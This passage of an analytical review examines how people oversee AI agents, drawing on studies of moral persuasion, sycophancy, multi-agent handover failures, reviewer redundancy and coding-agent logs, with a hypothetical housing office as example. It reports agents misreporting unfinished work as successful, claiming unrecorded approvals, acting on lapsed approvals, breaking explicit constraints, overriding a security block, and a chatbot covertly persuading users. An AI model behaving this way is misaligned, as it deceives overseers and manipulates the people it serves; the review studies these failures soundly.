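An AI system can also change the standards by which a person judges. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge twenty moral dilemmas alone, then a week later while discussing each one with a version of GPT-4o, and then alone again two weeks after that. The model reasoned from moral rules that nobody should break for about half the participants, and from whatever would produce the most overall well-being for the rest. The researchers separately scored how closely people's answers followed rules and how much they were based on consequences.

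Each group moved towards its model's principle and did not change significantly on the other principle. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.9 standard deviations on rules and about 1.0 on consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were still substantial, at about 0.5 and 0.7.

Lyu and colleagues think that people had internalised the principles. But the dilemmas were the same each time, so participants may instead have remembered an argument about a particular case. A second experiment found that the shifts carried over to opinions about social and political policies, which is evidence against that explanation.

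*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 53 people. Participants used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings barely changed after neutral conversations about other acts.

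This result is harder to interpret because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle by chance when people give them again. The neutral conversations are a poor check for this drift because the acts in them had started near the middle on average. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out the problem.

They also conclude that participants were largely unaware of the persuasion, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. This is indirect evidence, since a person can notice that someone is trying to persuade them and still like that person. A better test would have been to ask participants what they thought the chatbot was trying to do.

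### Flattery and willingness to see the other side

A chatbot can also affect people's judgment by agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were wrong in a dispute. Forum members had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

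The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering or a less flattering model. The flattered group rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of how right they were. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain these differences. Participants still rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

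Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. A new finding was that even one conversation with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility.

These were private quarrels, but people may want the same reassurance at work. Suppose Karim refuses a family and asks an agent whether he was right. If the agent just tells him he applied the rule correctly, he may be less likely to reopen the file.

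### The case for AI moral advice

The same experiment somewhat supports the view that AI can improve moral judgment. People who talked to the less flattering model were more willing to repair a relationship than those who talked to the flattering one. But both groups got AI advice, so comparing them can't show whether flattery made people less willing than they would have been without advice, or pushback made them more willing.

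Other supporters point to how people rate the advice. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that models' moral judgments closely matched people's, and that some users found a model's moral advice at least as trustworthy as human advice. But high ratings are weak evidence that advice is good, because Cheng and colleagues' participants gave their highest ratings to the model that left them less willing to make amends.

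The triage results are better evidence because they don't depend on what people thought of the agent. In van den Bosch and colleagues' study, participants followed the ethical guidelines more often with an adviser, or when sharing the work, than alone. Practice may explain some of this, because everyone did the solo round first.

In Lyu and colleagues' study, each group came to give more weight to one moral consideration without giving significantly less to the other. This might count as better reasoning, but chance determined which consideration each person came to weigh more heavily. If half a city's officers used one model and half used the other, they might disagree more about the last grant than before.

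*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* retold everyday disputes in different ways and found that the verdicts of four models held up fairly well against superficial edits but were highly sensitive to the point of view from which the story was told. This weakens the further argument that a model could be more consistent than a tired official. Such sensitivity would be a serious flaw in the housing office, where one file might contain the tenant's account of an eviction and another the landlord's. Even perfect consistency would not be enough, since the ranking agent was entirely consistent in favouring doctors' letters.

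### What counts as a correct answer

To say that a person chose badly, a researcher needs something to compare the choice with. These experiments used very different standards.

| Experiment | Standard | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | The number on the die, or the income earned | Covers only honesty |
| Van den Bosch and colleagues | An expert's reading of the triage guidelines | Breaking a guideline can sometimes serve its purpose |
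| Verhagen and colleagues | The point at which people in a survey became uncomfortable with a machine deciding | Comfort does not show who would decide better |
| Cheng and colleagues | The verdict of a Reddit forum | The forum hears one side, and its norms are probably mostly American |
| Lyu and colleagues; Teng and colleagues | None, since they measured only change | Cannot show whether people's judgment improved |

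The difficulty with guidelines came up during the triage experiment. Some participants sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to a ward, although the guidelines called for intensive care, because they expected someone in greater danger to arrive later. They broke the guidelines for one patient in order to follow them better for the group as a whole, and scoring each decision separately would count that choice as an error.

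If the man with heart failure and the mother who will lose her home on Friday really are on a par, no expert could say which applicant to choose. Researchers could still assess how an officer chose by checking whether she read both files, gave a reason she would accept in other cases, and would choose the same way if the landlord's account came first. An AI adviser might help with all of this without recommending either applicant.

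### Feeling responsible, choosing worse and taking the blame

Ruth could feel less responsible for the agents' list than for one she wrote herself, choose no worse than before, and still take all the blame if the family in the car was harmed. Feeling responsible, choosing well and being blamed are separate outcomes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

There is reasonable evidence that people feel less responsible when an AI system acts for them. The health professionals did not feel responsible for the autonomous agent's decisions, and the participants in the later triage experiment felt less moral load. In the drone experiment described earlier, people felt less connected to a crash when they had no meaningful choice. A lighter moral load isn't necessarily bad, because it may partly be relief from stress.

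The best evidence that people make worse ethical choices when they work with AI comes from the die task, where people cheated more because they could instruct the machine vaguely. The task doesn't show that they cheated because they felt less responsible, since Köbis and colleagues found no clear result when they asked about emotions. In the triage experiment, compliance with the guidelines was lower when the agent worked alone, but the agent was making those decisions, so the drop is not evidence that the participants' own judgment got worse.

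These experiments reveal least about blame from other people. Köbis and colleagues had outsiders rate how dishonest the instructions seemed, and the outsiders saw no difference between those written for machines and those written for people. But they were judging a text, and nobody had come to harm. Verhagen and colleagues cite research in which people blamed more autonomous agents less than less autonomous ones. That concerns the machine's share of the blame, and leaves open how much falls on the person beside it. (A later section covers real accidents in which the nearest person took the blame.)

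To measure blame directly, researchers could describe the same harm to two groups of city residents. One group would read that Ruth ranked the applicants herself, and the other would read that she signed the agents' list. Both groups would then say how much blame Ruth, the city and the company that supplied the agents deserved.

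## Studies of teams with several people and many agents

An office's agents usually get their instructions from several people. Karim wrote the rule about households with nowhere to sleep, Ruth signs the payments, and the finance director wants a lower cost per household. All three speak for the city, and the orchestrator turns what they say into tasks for the four working agents. If Karim's rule and the director's target conflict over a large family, the orchestrator may choose between them by how it words the task, before anyone knows there was a conflict. Each person can then believe that one of the others made the choice.

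A handover between two agents can also decide a case. If the intake agent shortens the letter from the family in the car to "no fixed address", nobody reviews that phrase, because officers review only plans and payments. The outcome of the family's application then depends on a summary that no officer has read.

Researchers can count such errors in experiments on agents alone, and they can see how one checker affects another in experiments on people who share a checking task. Neither kind of experiment can show how a whole office would behave.

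### How many agents one person can serve

In robotics, fan-out is the largest number of robots one person can control effectively. Researchers estimate it by dividing the time a robot can run unattended by the time it needs from the person, then adding one. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, defines the unattended time as how long a person can ignore a robot before its error passes some limit.

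If an agent can run for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of Ruth's time, the estimate is that she can supervise 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6 agents. While one runs, she serves the other five. Six agents take up all 12 minutes of each 12-minute cycle, so one phone call will leave agents waiting.

Suppose each request also waits 3 minutes before she deals with it. Adding the wait to the denominator gives 10 ÷ (2 + 3) + 1 = 3 agents. This is reasonable if she spends the three minutes remembering what the agent was doing. It is a rougher estimate if the requests are queuing, because several can wait at once. The wait also depends on the number of agents, which the formula is supposed to find. In the experiment in *Introducing ROADS* (2025), remote operators helped automated vehicles past road works, and the average wait per request grew as operators received more requests.

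The early experiments used simulated robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood had people assign goals to robots in a search task, and the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. They suspected that the plateau depended heavily on the task, and the 2014 paper found some tasks with no plateau. Other researchers found that interface design made a large difference. The figure of eight therefore applies to one task and one interface, and it would be a mistake to use it to set staffing levels in an office.

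The formula may fit written work especially badly. A neglected robot tends to stop or wander off, so a supervisor can see that it needs attention. The ranking agent could follow the wrong criterion for a year with no visible sign, which would make its unattended time look almost unlimited.

A reviewer can also shorten the other quantity by reviewing badly. If Ruth signs each agent's work in ten seconds, her estimated capacity under the formula is 61 agents. In the silent-defect experiment, people averaged 10.8 minutes when they caught the defect and 5.8 when they missed it. If those were review times for agents that run for ten minutes, the less effective reviewing would produce the higher estimate, 2.7 agents compared with 1.9.

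Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents produce dense material faster than people can review it, and that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgment to careful analysis in the middle of a task. An officer supervising six agents may have to make that switch every two minutes, each time for a different file.

Agents with similar accuracy can also need different amounts of human attention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. For each to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. In the housing office, that would mean reviewing about sixteen applications a morning instead of twelve.

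### Errors in the handovers between agents

Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied seven popular systems in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) and identified 14 kinds of failure, broadly grouped into poor system design, misalignment between agents and weak verification. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites research in which roughly one in three failures came from poor coordination between agents.

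Agent runs often succeed despite errors. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, examined 1,828 runs for local errors that did not decide the outcome by themselves. They found at least one such error in 54.3% of successful runs and 75.2% of failed ones. An AI model labelled the errors, and two people who audited a sample agreed with most of its labels. The most common types were failed tool use (24.5%), wrong actions (23.0%), unnecessary actions (16.4%) and fabricated information (15.3%).

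The agent that made the error corrected it or worked around it in 34.6% of the 3,044 cases found. The orchestrator stepped in for 9.8%, and another working agent repaired 1.4%. Agents carried 17.6% forward uncorrected, and most of the rest were trivial. The 1.4% figure is discouraging for a city that relies on its agents to catch each other's mistakes, though most of these systems ran on models that are now old.

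An orchestrator's accuracy can also depend on how much it sees of its sub-agents' work. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) gave the same factual questions to a single agent with web search and to an orchestrator that had to pass them to sub-agents and received only their final answers. On facts from before the models' training ended, both arrangements were right 77% of the time. On more recent facts, the single agent was right 75% of the time and the orchestrated system 66%.

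Part of the gap arises because orchestrators alter the question when they delegate it. One question concerned *The Night We Met*, a novel published in 2026. GPT-5, the orchestrator, requested the release year of a song with that title from its sub-agent. The sub-agent returned 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel. Delegation is most useful when an orchestrator lacks recent knowledge, but that is also when it is most likely to misdescribe the information needed.

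Reports of problems also got lost. When a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected questions correctly, compared with 54% when delegation was compulsory. A single agent can see that a page failed and try another, while an orchestrator depends on the sub-agent to report the failure. Stojanovska and colleagues told sub-agents to report such failures, but this helped only a little.

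*AppSci-Bench* (2026) describes a handover much like the one that leaves out the family in the car. An orchestrator asked a sub-agent to write a program to review contracts for compliance, but didn't pass on the name of the field that held the attached file. The finished program looked for the file under three other names and never read the contract. The paper distinguishes this from cases where the orchestrator never obtained the detail and cases where the sub-agent received it and still got it wrong. The city would want to make the same distinction because the remedies differ. A detail lost between agents calls for a better handover, one never obtained calls for a better question, and one received but used wrongly calls for a better agent.

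Letting agents discuss their answers doesn't reliably help. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. In 94.9% of these debates, the agents failed to recover from a mistake or take up a correction, and in 83.4%, sometimes the same debates, there were problems with how the group reached agreement. Successful debates also contained many errors, but agents stuck with a wrong framing of the question in only 8% of successful debates, compared with 60% of failed ones.

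Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and the larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Letting agents retrieve documents made a much larger difference, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that required several facts. The housing office would probably gain more from giving the ranking agent the original letters than from adding four more ranking agents.

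### Agents that answer to different principals

The city's agents may also deal with agents that work for a landlord or a benefits agency. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, ranging from legal work to contract negotiations. Each agent had its own principal, private files and instructions, and the models were fairly recent.

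They sorted 20 kinds of failure into four categories: finding and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully for the principal. They don't estimate how often each occurs. Several concern authority directly:

- An agent that passed on a task dropped or changed its limits, such as a price ceiling or a requirement for approval.
- An agent acted on an approval that had lapsed.
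- An agent reported "Approved and filed" when the lead agent could find no record of approval.
- A security agent marked a software package "BLOCK", and the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway.
- The final record did not show which principal's instruction had authorised an action.

No agent in any run checked another agent's factual claim against a source. If a landlord's agent wrote that a tenant had no arrears, the city's agent would probably accept it. Sometimes agents noticed a contradiction and did nothing about it.

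None of this necessarily showed in the final result. In one dispute over a service contract, both sides filed the same $24,000 settlement, and it passed all ten checks of the outcome. But the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the fault, and a manager who saw only the settlement would have had no reason to suspect it.

The runs show what people would have to notice, but not whether a real lawyer or buyer would have stepped in, because these principals existed only as written briefs.

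### What the orchestrator's summary would reveal

*MAESTRO* (2026) ran 12 example systems repeatedly, and its results suggest that an orchestrator's summary can hide failures. About 75% of the failures were silent, meaning that the system finished and returned a plausible but unusable answer. The rest were explicit, such as an empty answer, a crash or a timeout.

Missing or underspecified answers were the largest group, at 48% of all failures. A reader who knew what the answer should contain could notice many of these. Wrong facts or names made up another 28%, and to catch those, a reader would need to already know the correct answer or check another source.

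| Failure | What a person who reads only the summary could notice |
|---|---|
| Missing or vague answer | The gap, if she knows what belongs there |
| Web page or tool that failed | Nothing, unless the orchestrator reports it |
| Request altered on its way to a sub-agent | Perhaps an odd date or name |
| Detail dropped in a handover | Nothing |
| False statement that a document was not provided | The statement, which she could test by asking who else might have it |
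| Missing or lapsed approval | Nothing, unless the summary shows who approved what, and until when |
| Agents agreeing too early on a wrong answer | Only the agreement, which may reassure her |

A fixed form would move some of these failures into the first row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends structured handoffs, in which agents pass information in a set format that software can check for completeness. If the intake agent had to fill in "where the household slept last night", a dropped detail would leave a blank that software or Ruth could spot. The form would not reveal a false entry or capture details nobody had thought to ask for.

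### Whether a second checker helps

Managers might add reviewers to catch more errors. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) gives an optimistic calculation in which each reviewer independently detects 70% of the remaining faults, so two reviewers detect 91% of all faults and three detect 97.3%.

Using several reviewers works much less well when each one misses most problems. The testers in Anthropic's trial blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands, so two independent testers would block about 25%, and it would take sixteen to reach 90%.

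The arithmetic also holds only if the checkers don't influence each other. Psychologists have long observed social loafing, in which people put less effort into a task in a team than alone. Cymek tested for it by having people search simulated mammograms for a rare target, the letter E hidden in visual noise.

In the first experiment, the second inspector could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, and two inspectors together found 70.9%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent people. The pairs showed no sign of loafing, but they also raised more false alarms.

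In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a reliable colleague. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 seconds for first inspectors. In the last quarter of the images, where the marks stopped appearing, second inspectors found about a third of the targets, about the same share as people working alone. So a second check still helped, even though the people doing it searched faster.

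Loafing seems to be a greater risk when people have other tasks or monitor something at the same time. Cymek reviews two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than individuals. In a simulated chemical plant, two people together verified no more of the automated decisions than one person alone. Ruth and Karim would be in a similar position if they glanced at the same list between telephone calls. They would do better to judge the files separately and then compare. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches also requires separate verification.

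People may also loaf when a machine has checked the work first. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students inspected circuit boards, either alone or after a robot that had marked about 95% of the defects. Of the five defects the robot missed, students who followed it found 3.3 on average, while those who worked alone found 4.2.

The students who followed the robot still took their time and examined nearly the whole surface of each board. Cymek and colleagues suspect that the students paid less attention as they looked, which would not show up in a log of time spent or areas viewed. The students still improved on the robot's work. If they left its correct marks in place, 1.7 of the 96 defects would have got past both student and robot, compared with 0.8 if the students had searched as well as people did alone.

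In all these tasks, the material being searched contained the target. Ruth and Karim, however, could work separately and carefully from the orchestrator's list and both miss the family in the car, because neither has the letter, so the second reader would add nothing. It would be more useful for one of them to read a sample of letters without seeing the list. A second AI reviewer could have the same weakness if it shares the first one's information or model. Pitre and colleagues found that groups of agents built on one model failed to recover from errors more often than mixed groups, perhaps because they shared blind spots.

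### Arrangements for keeping authority clear

An office can make it clearer who decides by naming one decider for each decision, ranking its principals, setting dates when authority must be renewed, and recording who chose what. Shekkizhar and colleagues used scenarios with several principals but no live people, and Cymek studied human inspection teams without AI agents, so neither study can show whether these arrangements help officers and agents who work together.

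| Arrangement | Example in the housing office | Evidence from these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | Karim sets the order of priority, and Ruth authorises payments | Tested among agents only, with mixed results |
| Ranked principals | The finance director sets the budget but can't change the order of priority | Proposal only |
| Renewal of authority | The priority rule expires after three months or when the model changes | Agents did act on lapsed approvals, but no test of the remedy |
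| Record of choices | Each rule carries a name, a date and a reason | Partial tests of better reporting and of repairing recorded errors |

The evidence on whether naming a decider helps is mixed. When Cemri and colleagues gave one agent the final say, success rose by 9.4%. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, a hierarchy stopped agents from switching back and forth between answers but did not reduce failures overall, and explicit roles had no detectable effect. Giving someone the final say can settle a disagreement, but the decider still needs good information to choose correctly.

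Whoever holds a role also needs a way to enforce their decisions. The security agent that wrote "BLOCK" had the right role and the right answer, but the other agent could ignore it. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' auctions, by contrast, the rules awarded the sale to the highest authorised bid, and deceptive bidders lost. The city's payment software already holds payments until Ruth signs, and the city could similarly have software reject any list that breaks Karim's order of priority.

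A model can make mistakes if the city lets it assign roles. *PerspectiveGap* (2026) found that models writing instructions for a team of agents mixed up which role was responsible for which document, so engineers still had to inspect the instructions and repair them.

A single ranking of principals from top to bottom would probably work badly. The finance director may be senior to Karim but have no authority to decide that illness matters more than homelessness. Principals have to be ranked by subject, and some cases will fall under two subjects. For example, a large family that needs an expensive room raises a question of both budget and priority. If the principals responsible for those subjects disagree, the orchestrator should send the conflict to both of them, or to someone above them, because following the more senior person's instruction would settle it without anyone having considered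 it.

The argument for renewal comes partly from Lou and colleagues, who observe that an agent may not keep deciding in the same way. A model update, access to a new tool or accumulated memory can all change what it does, so an approval Karim gave in March may apply to an agent that behaves differently in June. Very frequent renewals would bring back the stream of approval prompts, so it may be better to renew approvals when the agent, the rule or the people in charge change.

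The indirect evidence is strongest for keeping records of what agents do. Huang and colleagues returned failed runs to the point of a recorded error, had an AI model correct it, and let the agents continue. In four of seven setups, the share of failed runs that then succeeded was 23 to 46 percentage points higher than when the agents continued without a correction. The other three setups showed no clear benefit. Finding the faulty step is therefore often useful, at least when the answer can be marked right or wrong.

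A log of every step would be too long for Ruth to read and might still omit the choice that mattered. The city could start with a shorter record that lists each rule affecting the order of names, who chose it, whom they consulted and when it expires. If nobody can say who chose to give doctors' letters the most weight, the city will know it still needs to assign that decision to someone.

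## Usage logs and interviews from people who work with agents

Companies that sell agents have a rough record of who chose what, because their systems log each instruction and action. Unlike the experiments, these logs cover large numbers of people doing real work, with their own projects at stake. Interviews can add people's reasons for what they do. Almost all of this evidence comes from programming.

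### Who makes the decisions in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model read each transcript and worked in three steps:

- It listed all the meaningful decisions in the session.
- It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
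- It attributed each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

Claude took more actions per instruction where it made a larger share of the decisions. The average was about ten, but it was about eight where the user made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

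Long runs can also result from good instructions. Claude took about 12 actions per instruction for users the model rated as experts at the task, compared with five for novices. The number of actions alone therefore can't show whether someone has given up control or has described the job well enough to let the agent work on its own.

Sessions with more expert users also went better. Novices reached a verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. But the model judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom, so this is nearly the same as finding that well-supervised sessions succeed more often.

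Counting decisions gives each one the same weight. Suppose Karim and the agents make ten planning decisions about a new list. Karim sets the number of grants, the payment cap, the deadline, the language of the letters and three other details. The agents choose which facts count as vulnerability, how to treat incomplete files and when the list is finished. Karim has made 70% of the decisions, the same as the average in Anthropic's study, but the agents have largely chosen who gets the money.

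An execution decision can matter as much. For example, the choice to read the doctors' letters first sounds like a detail of method, and a model listing the "meaningful" decisions might leave it out.

The model also has to credit either the person or the agent, even when the agent proposes a plan and the person accepts it, so the 70% could include plans that people approved with little scrutiny. Anthropic checked some of the model's other labels against automatic records and found, for example, that more than 90% of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. No automatic record shows who made a decision, and Anthropic concedes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a reliable standard.

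### Automatic approval and interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, compared Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work an agent does between one instruction and its next stop.)

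Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If this is right, supervision becomes better targeted with practice.

The other reading is that people check less as they get used to the agent, which would fit the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues warn about. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users intervene in fewer than 10% of turns.

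A rise in interruptions doesn't rule out this second reading, because people can also intervene by rejecting an approval prompt. Suppose a new user answers five prompts each turn and independently rejects each one 3% of the time, the overall rate in Anthropic's later figures. That person rejects at least one prompt in about 14% of turns, which is more than the 9% in which experienced users interrupt. Switching to automatic approval could therefore reduce total interventions even while interruptions rise.

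People interrupted Claude for different reasons. The most common, in 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to continue alone.

The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the product. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that the default settings make newcomers more likely to approve each action.

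To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to know which turns contained a serious error. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 turns, 100 of which contain a serious error.

| | New user | Experienced user with better aim | Experienced user acting from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns interrupted | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Interruptions that caught a serious error | 20 | 60 | 9 |
| Serious errors left alone | 80 | 40 | 91 |

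The two experienced users have the same interruption rate, but one catches most of the errors and the other does no better than chance. A company could measure real catch rates by planting harmless errors and following the same people from their first session to their 750th. It could also turn on automatic approval for a random half of willing users to test whether the setting itself changes how closely people watch. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing measures of how well people and systems oversee agents. Including a catch rate would make these measures more informative.

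### How often the agent asks and people object

Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. This suggests that the agent can recognize some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions, as agents did in the benchmarks described earlier.

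The agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When the agent offers a choice, the person decides, but the agent writes the list of options, which leaves out any approach it didn't consider.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. In these logs, which are independent of Anthropic's, people interrupted Claude Code more often (3.5% to 5.2% of turns) than it asked for clarification (about 3%). Anthropic found the reverse, and Baumann and colleagues call the low rate of asking surprising. The two teams may have counted different things, since Anthropic's breakdown includes stops to gather test results or request passwords. Developers who publish their logs may also differ from Anthropic's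 customers in general.

Interruptions are a small part of how people oversee agents. Developers corrected the agent's finished work, rejected it or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent had written more than 99% of the code they saved to the project, so these developers were not passive.

Despite the developers' frequent objections, code had more new security weaknesses where the agent had written nearly all of it. An automated scanner found 0.47 per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 where people had written everything. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that frequent objections aren't proof of effective oversight. Developers also kept a larger share of the agent's code when it wrote nearly everything, and Baumann and colleagues can't tell whether that code was better or developers checked it less closely.

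Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at what developers object to. Their 20,574 sessions include more than 5,000 from an early release of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies overlap. A model found 16,118 episodes in which a developer pushed back, and some episodes fell into several groups:

- In 38%, the agent had broken an explicit constraint, for instance by turning a small database change into a full migration.
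- In 27%, it had misread what the developer wanted. In nearly half of these, the request had left a gap, as when a developer asked for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever.
- In 23%, it had misreported its own work, for example by describing an unfinished task as a success.

Such breakdowns became less common over time, but a growing share of them were broken constraints and false reports. This is a problem for a supervisor who relies on the agent's summary.

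The logs showed a fix for only 9% of the episodes, and 91% of those fixes needed an explicit correction from the developer. The second figure is partly a result of the method, so it is weaker evidence that people are essential than it seems. Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected, which excludes mistakes that the agent noticed and repaired first, mistakes that nobody noticed, and mistakes that a developer fixed by hand without objecting.

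### How seventeen developers supervised their agents

The interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues cover some of what happens outside the logs. They took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at the same large technology company as the researchers.

Some developers spent a lot of time configuring their agents before the work started. One kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another constantly revised a file of standing instructions, which they called their most important asset. Others kept the default settings. One developer had no say in the configuration because a different team had set up the agent and probably chosen its model.

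Developers put more effort into planning with the agent. They questioned its proposals, split large jobs into pieces they could test separately, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves to show what they meant. One learned to plan this way after an agent made an important technical decision, forgot it hours later and made a different one elsewhere in the project. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 logged sessions, also found developers asking for lasting planning documents and setting explicit limits on the agent's actions, so the habit extends beyond the people interviewed.

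The people Dhanorkar and colleagues studied rarely watched an agent while it worked. When they did, they mostly skimmed, or reacted to a rough sign such as an unusually long run. A developer who noticed an agent going wrong found it easier to stop it and start again with a better prompt than to correct it partway through. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that people could skip live monitoring because they had given the agents small, quick tasks. That explanation may fit less well now. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, uses logs from OpenAI's Codex to show that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take a human expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

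People did most of their checking afterwards, and how thoroughly they checked depended on the job. One developer read and approved every line that went into a larger system, because colleagues would ask in meetings how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Reviewing was slow because people found the agent's code harder to read than their own, and because each correction could change other parts of the code, so that they had to start the review again.

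### Shortcuts in checking

To cope, developers relied on four shortcuts. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. That seems fair, since nobody can read everything, but each shortcut depends on an assumption that is sometimes false.

Some people treated the plan as a reliable guide to the agent's work. One read the plan, objected to anything they disliked, and didn't care what the agent did in between. This works only if the agent keeps to the plan, and the broken constraints in the logs suggest that agents often don't. It also fails when the plan doesn't cover something, as in the aquarium example.

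Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer had the agent run the tests and show the results, because these were easier to review than the code. Another thought that people could ignore the code if the tests captured everything the designer wanted. Tests that thorough are hard to write, as the silent-defect experiment showed.

A third shortcut was to skim for anything odd. One developer compared the agent's changes with the reasons it gave for them, and felt reassured when they matched. A match shows that the agent was consistent, but both the changes and the reasons could still be wrong.

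Finally, developers trusted the agent more when they knew less. One admitted relying on the model when it used an unfamiliar library, and another gained confidence when two different agents agreed. In the most telling case, a developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month before. They said they had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". A log of that review would look very good, and the developer described the release as a success. The problem is noticeable only because they mentioned how new the language was to them.

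People can only describe what they noticed, so interviews can't reveal lapses that leave no such trace. Researchers would find more of these lapses by replaying a recorded session with the developer and stopping wherever the agent went wrong.

### What "human control" means in two online communities

People who all want human control may want different things. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two Reddit communities during roughly their first week, in January and February 2026. One discusses OpenClaw, software for running an agent on one's own machine. The other discusses Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch.

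Shi and DiFranzo conclude that OpenClaw users understood control as limits on action, such as permissions, spending limits and ways to undo a mistake. In the Moltbook community, control had more to do with legitimacy, which included whether a post really came from an agent, who was responsible for it, and how seriously to take it. Similarly, in the housing office, Ruth might want a button that stops payments, while an applicant might want to know whether a person wrote the refusal letter.

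The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Software sorted 698 discussion threads into three topics by the words they used, and one analyst decided which theme each topic represented. This method classed 55% of the OpenClaw threads and 20% of the Moltbook threads as being about human control, yet "control", "approval" and "permission" are not among the ten most typical words of any topic. It also classed 79% of the Moltbook threads as being about reliability rather than legitimacy or trust. The two communities clearly talked about different things, but these percentages are poor evidence of what either meant by control.

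### Other companies and other kinds of work

Johnston and colleagues found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once. Inside OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and their time for reading it can't have grown as much.

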